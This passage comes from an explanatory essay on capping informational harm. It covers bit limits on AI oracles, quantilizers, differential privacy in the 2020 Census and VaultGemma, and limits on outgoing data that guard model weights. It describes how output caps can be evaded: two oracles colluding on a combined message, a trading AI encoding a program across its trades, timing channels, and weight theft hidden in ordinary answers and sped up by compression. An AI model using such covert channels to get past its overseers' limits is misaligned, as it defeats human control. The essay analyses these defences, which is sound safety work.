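### Someone who is already trying

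Comparing the AI's message with no message at all would be more useful, and the proof allows this for a person who is already trying to cause harm. Without the AI, that person could write all $N$ messages on slips of paper, draw one at random and act on it. If they already make the best use of what they know, their chance of success must be at least as good as it would be with this method. The AI's message can therefore multiply the baseline chance, the probability that the harm would happen without it, by at most $N$. The chemist's 16 answers reach this limit exactly, turning a 1 in 65,536 chance of picking the right entry from a list of that length into certainty.

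Computer scientists who study quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program reveals about a secret such as a password, have a more general version of this result. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes an adversary's benefit with a gain function $g(w,x)$, the amount gained by choosing action $w$ when the truth is $x$. Gain functions can represent many situations, such as guessing part of a secret or guessing it within several tries.

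Let $\pi_x$ be the probability that the adversary gives to $x$ beforehand, and let $C_{x,m}$ be the probability that the program sends message $m$ when the truth is $x$. After each message the adversary takes the best available action, so the expected gain is the left side of

$$\sum_m \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, C_{x,m}\, g(w,x) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_m \max_x C_{x,m}\Big) \times \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x).$$

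Replacing each $C_{x,m}$ by the largest probability that $m$ has under any truth gives the right side. This can't reduce the total, because gains are never negative. The last factor is the best expected gain without any message. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves the result for non-negative gain functions by the same steps. No probability exceeds 1, so with $N$ messages the sum in brackets is at most $N$.

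Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, published two years after their first paper. Surprisingly, one number, which depends only on the program, limits the gain for every possible aim and every state of prior knowledge. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes that for any program, some combination of aim and prior knowledge reaches the limit, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

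In one of Alvim and colleagues' examples, a system holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program reveals one randomly chosen user's name and password. There are about a million possible messages, or 20 bits, but the factor is only $2^{10}$ because the random name gives no information about the passwords. For an adversary who wants to guess every password, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still negligible. For an adversary who wants to break into any one account, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both increases are 1,024-fold, so the ratio alone can mislead, as it can with uplift.

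Randomness can make a message less useful to an adversary. Suppose an AI randomly gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question one time in four. Each answer then has a probability of at most 0.75, so the factor is 1.5 instead of 2. Differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, uses random noise in a similar way.

A cap on the average number of bits would be much weaker than a cap on the number of possible messages. Suppose a door has a 64-bit code, and a program reveals the whole code one time in 64 and nothing otherwise. On average it reveals one bit, but an intruder's chance of opening the door rises from about one in $10^{19}$ to one in 64. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the general point that the usual average measure suits many uses of a channel but is a poor guide when an adversary sees only one output.

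All of this assumes an adversary who already chooses the best action available, but real people may never have considered that action. A pointer to a public fact, one of Bostrom's attention hazards, could turn someone with almost no chance of success into a serious threat. The comparison with no message then fails, because that person would not have looked without the message, though the comparison with a random message still holds, since a random message would sometimes point to the same fact.

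### How quickly the limit runs out

The table applies the bound to a harm with a baseline chance of one in a billion, which is about $2^{-30}$.

| What the AI may choose | Bits | Factor | Highest possible chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| One of 32 answers | 5 | 32 | 1 in 31 million |
| One of 1,024 answers | 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| One of about a million answers | 20 | about a million | about 1 in 950 |
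| One of about a billion answers | 30 | about a billion | no useful limit |
| Any eight bytes | 64 | about $10^{19}$ | no useful limit |

These are upper limits, and almost all 30-bit messages would not change the harm. But beyond 30 bits, the bound rules nothing out. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey up to 17 bits per token, so two tokens could exceed 30 bits.

Bits also accumulate across answers. An AI that chooses twice from 1,024 answers has chosen one of 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs, so two 10-bit answers carry 20 bits. At ten bits a day, the limit in the example would run out in three days. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with two oracles. People who believe any 5-bit message is safe may ask one oracle for the first half of a 10-bit answer and the other for the second half. Each half comes from a safe list, but the combination is one of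 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend verifying and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second, which removes the oracles' incentive to cooperate on a dangerous message. This would not stop a malicious user from collecting useful answers one at a time.

Bits add, so an operator can cap their total, but it is hard to decide whose bits to count together. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some disaster, and each asks the AI one yes-or-no question. If they act separately, each person's chance at most doubles, and the expected number of disasters rises from 0.001 to at most 0.002. If they pool their answers, they hold a million bits and the bound is useless. The operator would have to count everyone's answers toward one cap, or know which users are working together. Customers who split DNA orders across suppliers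 create the same difficulty.

The cap passes the metering test too, because a machine can count the options without understanding them. But it must count all of them. If the AI may decline to answer, silence counts as one more option. If it can choose which second of a minute to reply in, that adds nearly six bits (60 possibilities), so a yes-or-no answer can carry nearly seven. Engineers can remove the timing options by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Limits on how much data may leave a computer holding a valuable AI model rely on the same kind of counting, with far larger numbers.

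### The baseline for persuasion

Someone who doesn't want to cause harm wouldn't draw slips of paper and act on them, so for persuasion the only available baseline is the harm from a random message that the person believes is the AI's answer. Nobody has measured this harm, and it depends heavily on the list of possible answers. If a town's emergency staff will do whatever an AI tells them about whether to evacuate, a random answer is dangerous half the time, so one bit is enough for a disaster. If a laboratory asks which of 1,024 alloys to test next, a random answer only wastes a little time.

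Christiano's proposed search for attacks is one way to estimate the baseline. If testers read 100 million random messages and none of them works as an attack, they can be 95% confident that a random message succeeds less than three times in 100 million. A ten-bit choice from the same kind of messages would succeed at most about three times in 100,000. At 25 bits the bound would again be useless. Such a result would be good evidence that short answers rarely work as attacks, but nobody appears to have carried out the search. It would also miss slow effects, such as a message that makes an overseer slightly too trusting.

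So the cap meets the threshold test only for tiny answers, and only where someone knows that the baseline is very low. Zero bits are safe, and each further bit at most doubles the expected harm. But unlike the ignition threshold of a gas, the baseline changes whenever the recipients learn something or gain new equipment.

### Choosing from trusted actions

The baseline can also be what people ordinarily do, instead of a random pick from a list someone wrote, with a limit on how far an AI may depart from it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, introduces such a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, called a quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is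 to take it.

The proof is similar to the one for messages. If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability $p(a)$, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most $p(a)/q$, because it spreads the same weights over a fraction $q$ of the total. If $c(a)$ is the cost of the action and costs are never negative, then

$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of a trusted action}.$$

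A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions does at most ten times as much expected harm as sampling from the trusted distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. In MIRI's example, an AI meant to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. Its measure of success might rank that plan highly, but people would almost never carry it out, so a quantilizer almost never would either.

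A quantilizer is closely related to an oracle limited to a few bits. Suppose 1,024 trusted people each write a plan and the AI chooses one. The AI contributes only ten bits, however long the plans are. It can pick a particular bad plan only if one of the 1,024 people wrote it, so the chance that it does is at most 1,024 times the chance that a single person would write that plan. The expected harm is therefore at most 1,024 times that of following one person's plan. This allows much more useful output than a short list of answers, because the people supply most of the content.

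The protection this gives depends largely on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human plans do harm one time in a thousand, ten bits of selection can multiply that probability by about a thousand, which leaves no useful limit. If another AI writes the plans, the bound only limits harm relative to that AI's average. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Ordinary plans might then look harmless on average because their good and bad outcomes cancel, while the quantilizer makes the bad ones more likely. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

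Quantilizers also do badly when they act repeatedly, because the bits add up across actions as they do across answers. Taylor illustrated this with a share-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Letting the AI choose any one trade freely, instead of by coin toss, at most doubles the expected harm. But suppose another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the record as a program once it has a million entries. The AI could write any program of that length, a danger that bounding each trade separately would miss. Over the whole sequence, the bound on expected harm would grow by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

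### The energy in a message

Sending a message uses energy, but an energy cap would probably be a poor way to limit an AI to a few bits, because the energy per bit can be tiny. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, as *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) explains. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, according to Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016), which reports that laboratory experiments in 2012 and later have supported the limit. The principle doesn't set a minimum for sending a bit, but it gives an idea of the scale.

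By Landauer's limit, erasing the 376 bytes of the Slammer worm takes at least $9 \times 10^{-18}$ joules. Igniting hydrogen can take as little as 20 microjoules, which is still about two trillion times as much. Real computers use far more energy per bit than Landauer's limit, but they use roughly the same amount for a harmless message as for a worm of the same length. An energy limit low enough to stop dangerous messages would therefore stop nearly all communication.

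### What a few bits are good for

The proof also applies to benefits, since neither the slips of paper nor the quantilizer depends on whether an outcome is good or bad. An AI that sends $k$ bits can multiply the expected benefit of a random answer by at most $2^k$. A cap on bits is therefore most useful when a random answer already has a fair chance of helping and almost no chance of doing harm.

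Choosing the next alloy fits this description. If one of 1,024 candidates is much better than the rest, a random choice finds it about 0.1% of the time, while a good AI can identify it every time with ten bits. If a random choice has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the same ten bits can raise that chance to at most about one in a million. The laboratory gains a great deal for a small and known risk, if its one-in-a-billion estimate is right.

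An AI limited to a few bits cannot write software. Almost no random string of characters is a working program, so writing one takes thousands of bits, and with that many bits the bound allows practically any harm. A developer could have people write 1,024 programs and let the AI choose the best, which takes only 10 bits, but most customers pay for an AI to write the program.

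## The privacy budget

A cap on bits stops being useful after a few words, because each extra bit can double the harm. Differential privacy limits one kind of informational harm however long the output is, so it is the best counterexample to the claim that such harms can't be capped. It protects people whose records a data holder analyses, such as patients in a medical study. The data holder adds random noise to the results, so that they would look much the same without any one person's record.

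Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it as follows. Let $x$ be a database, and let $y$ be the same database with one person's record added or removed. A randomised method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(y) \in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the privacy loss. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output can't depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The privacy budget is the total $\varepsilon$ that a data holder allows across all releases.

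### A survey answered with coins

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have committed some offence. Each participant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An offender therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

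If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a participant is an offender, a "yes" should raise that to only about 3%. The researcher can still estimate the total. If a fraction $p$ of participants are offenders, the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{p}{2},$$

so $p$ is twice that share minus a half. The noise makes the estimate less precise. If 10% of people are offenders, the researcher needs about nine times as many participants as in a survey where everyone simply tells the truth.

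Asking the same person again weakens the protection. Ten "yes" answers, with fresh coins each time, are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 times as likely from an offender as from anyone else, and would raise the employer's estimate from 1% to 99.8%. An offender answers "yes" all ten times only about 6% of the time, but eight "yes" answers out of ten would still raise the estimate from 1% to 88%.

### Losses add up

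The same multiplication applies to any series of releases. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record can change the first by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, so it can change the product by at most

$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}.$$

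Computer scientists call this composition. A data holder can set a total and stop answering questions once it is spent.

A program can keep this account without understanding the questions, which is a great advantage over checking them one by one. Dwork and Roth give the example of two questions about a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. A program that looked for such pairs might reveal information by refusing to answer, and if people can ask sufficiently complex questions, there may be no procedure that recognises every such pair. If noise is added to both answers, the subtraction gives only a noisy result, and the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the two epsilons.

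The privacy budget also avoids a problem with the cap on bits, which required the operator to know which users were pooling their answers. It covers everything the data holder releases about a person, whoever receives it, so people can't get around it by pooling. But two organisations with records on the same person each have their own budget, and usually nobody adds them together.

### Nothing done later increases the loss

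Suppose someone takes a differentially private output and does something with it, which we can write as a function $f$. Let $S$ be any set of final results, and let $T$ be the set of outputs that $f$ turns into a result in $S$. Then

$$\Pr[f(M(x)) \in S] = \Pr[M(x) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(y) \in T] = e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[f(M(y)) \in S].$$

The final result therefore obeys the same limit as the output. This is the post-processing theorem, which holds for any $f$ that doesn't use the private records again. The function could represent a journalist writing an article, an insurer making a decision or people reposting the output a million times. Downstream amplification therefore can't increase the factor by which a person's own record changes the chance of harm. If harm is never negative, the expected harm to someone in the database is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would have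 been without their record. The cap on bits allows a factor of $2^k$ for $k$ bits, but $e^{\varepsilon}$ doesn't depend on the length of the output.

The theorem also makes differential privacy hazard-agnostic, which removing names from records is not. Dwork and Roth give the example of the governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records someone identified by matching an "anonymized" dataset against the public voter roll. To prevent this, the people who removed the names would have had to foresee every other dataset an attacker might use. Noise of the right size protects against all of them, including datasets that don't exist yet.

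Most informational harms have no such theorem, because what a recipient later combines with a message can make it more dangerous.

Randomness is essential here. If a method without randomness gives different outputs for two databases, we can change the first into the second one record at a time, and at some step the output must change. Someone who knows all the other records can then use the output to work out the record changed at that step.

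### The 2020 United States Census

A person can change a count by at most one, so the noise needed to hide them doesn't depend on the size of the population. Dwork and Roth calculate that, with an epsilon of 1, a census could publish how many people have each of 10,000 first names and have a 95% chance that no figure is wrong by more than about 12 people. That error is tiny for a country of 300 million but would be large for a census block, the smallest area in the census, since occupied blocks average about 49 people.

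The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 results, dividing the budget among many statistics and several sizes of area. *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, from the California Department of Finance, reports that the bureau released test data in April 2021 with total epsilons of 4.5 and 12.2. The bureau aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the recorded figure at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people. Data users still wanted more accuracy for towns, tribal areas and racial groups. In June the Census Bureau (2021) settled on a total epsilon of 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing.

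PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* mentions strange results that remained in small areas, such as blocks with children but no adults, and areas with more occupied households than people. These mostly disappear when users combine areas. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes a bias that the Bureau introduced after adding the noise. Random noise can turn a small count negative, so the Bureau raised such counts and reduced others to keep the totals consistent. As a result, counts for small populations tend to be too high and some for larger ones too low. The post-processing theorem guarantees that these adjustments used no extra privacy budget, but not that the adjusted counts are accurate.

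The Census Bureau also published some figures exactly, outside the budget. Its *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) lists them as each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as dormitories. Exact figures like these increase the risk of disclosure, as the National Academies note, and the budget does not cap that added risk.

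In June 2026 the government abandoned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistics they publish. They must publish less detail instead or, as a last resort, withhold figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Census Bureau's chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find the 2030 data unusable, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). He has an interest in defending his own system, but the Bureau's explanation of the policy also accepts that the change may reduce what it can publish about small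 areas.

Differential privacy requires randomness, so the ban rules out any guarantee of this kind. Unless the Bureau withholds enough figures, publishing exact ones can leave people exposed to the subtraction that revealed X's status.

### A language model trained under the guarantee

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data, including personal details. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy. Training adjusted the weights in 100,000 small steps. At each step, the developers limited how much any one sequence of text could change the weights, then added noise to the combined change from about 518,000 sequences.

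The privacy loss over all the steps came to an epsilon of at most 2, a factor of about 7.4. Delta ($\delta$), which is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds epsilon, was about one in nine billion. Google published the weights, so anyone can query the model as often as they like, and by the post-processing theorem this doesn't increase the loss.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. The developers could include the same document up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For a group of $k$ sequences, Dwork and Roth's formulas multiply epsilon by $k$ and delta by $k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. Seven copies of a short document therefore have an epsilon of 14, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, and a delta of about one in 8,000.

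Even for a single sequence, VaultGemma's delta is fairly large. Dwork and Roth warn against a delta near one divided by the number of records, because a method could then satisfy the definition and still publish a few records in full. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, and its delta is about one divided by that number. Its training method doesn't publish sequences, though. Its developers tested for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some.

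Private training greatly reduces a model's ability. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The gap looks smaller in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scores the factual accuracy of longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. Privacy may not account for the whole difference, since VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

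### How large an epsilon still protects anyone

The table applies some of these epsilons to a harm that a person would have a one-in-a-million chance of suffering if their record were left out. It omits delta, which the Census Bureau's final method also uses.

| Use | Epsilon | Factor | Highest possible chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin-toss answer | 1.1 | 3 | 3 in a million |
| VaultGemma, for one sequence | 2 | 7.4 | 7 in a million |
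| Census test data, lower budget | 4.5 | 90 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Census test data, higher budget | 12.2 | about 200,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Final 2020 Census budget | 19.61 | about 330 million | no useful limit |

Dwork and Roth treat small epsilons as much alike, since a method that misses a target of 0.1 may still achieve 0.2. We learn much less from large ones. Dwork and Roth point out that when a method can't guarantee even an epsilon of 15, the breach could be anything from meaningless to exposure of the whole database. It may be meaningless because the worst output is very unlikely, or because an attacker doesn't know enough to recognise it.

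The best defence of the Census figure is that 19.61 is a total over many statistics, and an attacker seeking one fact about one person might be able to use only a small part of it. The Bureau argued that its budget struck the best balance between privacy and useful statistics, and that modern computers had made its older methods, mainly swapping records, ineffective against attempts to identify individuals. It could also publish the new program's code, whereas it had to keep the swapping methods secret.

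Critics reply that nobody knows how much protection remains. *Assessing the 2020 Census* concludes that the protection is "harder to know" at such high values. It adds that differential privacy may be the best approach, but that the Bureau has not made the case for it. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, calls the overall privacy guarantees of the Bureau's algorithm "poorly understood". The Bureau may well have improved on record swapping, but a budget of 19.61 does not by itself prove that anyone's privacy is protected.

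So differential privacy clearly passes the addition and metering tests, but it passes the threshold test only when epsilon is small. Even then, people have to choose the limit. The energy needed to ignite hydrogen doesn't depend on how much power customers want, but the Bureau raised its budget from 12.2 to 19.61 after data users asked for more accuracy, which multiplied the worst-case factor by about 1,650.

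### Why facts about the world get through

Dwork and Roth explain why a stricter definition, requiring that nobody learn anything new about a person from the output, can't work. If someone believes that everybody has two left feet, any honest statistics will change their mind about every person in the database. Dwork (2011) illustrates the same problem with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. The finding also benefits her by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy deliberately allows such findings, since they are the reason for doing the study.

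Dangerous capabilities mostly consist of such general knowledge. Sinha and colleagues intend VaultGemma to learn "knowledge about the world", and the guarantee does not distinguish safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. A model trained this way could provide as much uplift as an ordinary model with the same skills. VaultGemma is probably too weak to help anyone much, but better private training methods would make such models more capable.

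The guarantee protects a dangerous secret that occurs in only one training sequence. A model trained on that sequence is at most about 7.4 times as likely to reveal the secret as one trained without it, apart from delta. If the secret occurs in 100 sequences, the factor is $e^{200}$, which is effectively no limit. To cover a fact found in 10,000 sequences with a total epsilon of 2, the developer would need an epsilon of 0.0002 per sequence. That would also hide every harmless fact that is equally rare, and the model would be much weaker than VaultGemma. The developer could instead treat all documents about a dangerous subject as a single record, but someone would first have to list the dangerous subjects and decide which documents belong to each, so the method would no longer pass the metering test. Even then, the model might work out the secret from general chemistry.

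Differential privacy works because honest analysts and snoopers usually want different things from the same data. If an analyst is studying smokers in general and a snooper wants to know about Mary, added noise can hide Mary's data and leave the general finding almost intact. But a company designing medicines and a person designing a poison may both want to know which molecules are toxic, and noise that hid the answer from the poisoner would also hide it from the company.

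## Stolen model weights and limits on outgoing data

A single sentence can name a toxic molecule, but the weights of the most capable AI models can take up a terabyte or more. Weights are therefore one of the few kinds of dangerous information that a limit on outgoing data can protect from theft.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the misuse that most worries the company takes many exchanges over a long period, and that a thief could have as many as they liked. Stealing a model is also much cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than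 half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Three months or three milliseconds

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The whole file is a terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If only one megabit per second can leave the computers that hold it, copying it out takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 93\ \text{days}.$$

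The same line would carry the 376-byte Slammer worm in 3 milliseconds. A limit that delays the theft of the weights by three months therefore does nothing to stop a short harmful message.

For the weights, however, the limit works much like an energy cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an intruder can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, no matter how they got in. This is valuable because engineers can limit what comes out without knowing which kind of attack an intruder used. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct kinds.

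A limit on outgoing data has to cover every way the data can leave. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so a network limit won't stop someone who can copy the weights onto one and walk out.

### What developers do

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the computers that hold its weights. It called these controls preliminary and, unlike most of its security measures, experimental. Its report gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be so low that even an intruder who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed. The security standard that includes these controls doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company.

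RAND sets out five levels of security for weights. The fourth is meant to defeat most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers. It includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate, because RAND does not trust software to protect anything critical at that level. The fifth keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level. In April 2026 Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, still described limits on outgoing data as a promising defence and were looking for ways to make them tight enough without harming customers.

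### Room for customers' answers

Customers need far more than one megabit per second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a typical user receives ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes a day. If the limit allowed exactly that much, an intruder who took over the whole connection could copy a terabyte of weights in eight hours.

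Developers can tighten the limit by compressing the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of the size of its tokens, using a small language model to predict each next token. By my arithmetic from their figures, 30 kilobytes of plain text would shrink to about 1.4, and the whole service would send 140 gigabytes a day, so copying a terabyte would take a week. The small model also has to run outside the protected computers to decompress the answers. Images are a bigger problem, since one 1.5-megabyte image is as large as 50 days of uncompressed text for one user. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the ones holding the language model's weights send out only text.

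Rinberg and colleagues also propose a much tighter design. The strongest model answers only yes or no, and a weaker model outside the protected computers asks it questions and writes the reply. If the service handled a billion requests a day with ten yes-or-no answers each, 10 gigabits would leave the protected computers each day. Copying a terabyte would then take 800 days, even if the intruder controlled every answer.

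Ten bits convey little of the stronger model's ability. On a set of very hard exam questions that the strong model could answer and the weak one couldn't, the weak model got 7.9% right after ten answers from the strong model, compared with 6.5% when it answered its own questions. Even this result may overstate how well the design works, because the strong model could see the correct solution while answering.

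### Compression and patience

Weights can be compressed too, and a thief can accept more damage than a company serving customers can, because the thief can repair the model with some extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it briefly. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At the same rate, our trillion parameters would take up 144 gigabytes and leave in 13 days instead of 93.

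It's unclear how well this carries over to the largest models. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining. But measurements on a model with 70 billion parameters suggested that 0.1 bits per parameter might be enough, which would cut the 93 days to 28 hours. Brown and colleagues checked how closely those compressed weights matched the originals but did not fully test whether the model still worked.

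The limit on outgoing data does have a threshold, the smallest file from which a thief could rebuild a useful model, but nobody knows how small that is. It could also fall at any time as compression improves, unlike the ignition energy of hydrogen.

A limit on the rate of outgoing data doesn't limit the total. It slows theft, which helps only if someone is likely to notice. If the defenders have probability $p$ of catching the intruder each day, the chance that the intruder finishes a copy that takes $T$ days is $(1-p)^T$.

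| Chance of detection per day | Chance of finishing in 93 days | Chance of finishing in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 1% | 51% |

Brown and colleagues assume that an intruder has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, reasoning that the intruder would keep activity low enough to stay hidden. In their main scenario, defenders inspect outgoing traffic, so the intruder can only hide data in ordinary answers to accounts they control. With 200,000 such accounts receiving only text, copying a model the size they assume for GPT-4 would take 6,000 days, and the intruder would have a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance to 83%. Their test models kept nearly all their ability only at milder compression, and their calculation ignores the possibility that busier intruders are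 easier to catch. Still, the result suggests that a limit on outgoing data needs good detection too.

Attempts to make weights harder to steal have had modest results. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another idea is to keep rearranging the weights, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues undid this with little computation for one layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model was much harder.

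### A key too large to copy

Cryptographers have used the same idea with a secret whose size they can choose. An ordinary encryption key is 128 or 256 bits long, so malicious software can send it out almost instantly. In 2016 Mihir Bellare, Daniel Kane and Phillip Rogaway proposed big-key encryption, in which the key might fill a large part of a hard disk. To encrypt a message, the computer reads bits at random positions in the big key and derives a short key from them. It sends the list of positions with the message, so anyone who holds the whole big key can derive the same short key. Each message requires reading only a tiny part of the big key, so the main drawback is the storage it takes up.

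Suppose an intruder has managed to copy half of the big key. For each position, there is a 1/2 chance that they have the bit and otherwise they must guess, so they get it right with probability 3/4. If the computer reads 1,000 positions, the chance of getting them all right is

$$0.75^{1000} \approx 10^{-125}.$$

The intruder could do better by sending out a computed summary of the key instead of a copy of half of it. With a summary of that size, the intruder can guess each bit correctly at most about 89% of the time on average, and $0.89^{1000}$ is still only about $10^{-50}$. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway proved a bound that covers any kind of summary.

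Compression doesn't weaken big-key encryption the way it weakens the protection of model weights, because a random key can't be compressed without losing part of it. But the messages are still small, so an intruder inside the computer can decrypt one there and send out the text. The big key protects messages that arrive after the intruder has gone.

### Know-how and imitation

AI companies also have valuable secrets that take up very little space. RAND's 2024 report concentrates on weights partly because a model's architecture (the structure of its calculations) is so much smaller that an engineer could memorize it and take it with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of the most important techniques lack a natural "size defense" and could leak through a casual conversation. A 30-minute call contains about 4,500 words,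 which as text would pass through our one-megabit line in a fifth of a second.

Stolen know-how is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computers, data and skilled engineers to build a model. But a thief who has those can use the know-how for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it, which requires judging which ideas are sensitive.

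A rival can also imitate a model without stealing anything from inside the company, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported the same month that someone had sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy their reasoning. Both reports come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in discouraging imitation.

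If each of the 16 million answers were 4 kilobytes long, they would total 64 gigabytes, less than half the size of the compressed weights in our example. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped them, because they left as ordinary answers to customers. RAND recommends limiting how many requests one account can make, but Anthropic's figures imply only about 670 exchanges per account, so the developer has to work out which accounts belong together, as with DNA orders split across suppliers. An imitator still gets less than someone who steals the weights, because models trained on another model's answers usually perform much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues.

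### Links that carry data one way

An operator can block short harmful messages without reading them if the recipient doesn't need to receive any messages. Some power stations and other industrial plants use a one-way link, also called a data diode, to send readings from their control systems to the office network. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a sensor at the other. Neither office staff nor someone who has broken into their computers can send a command back through the fibre, because the office end has no light source.

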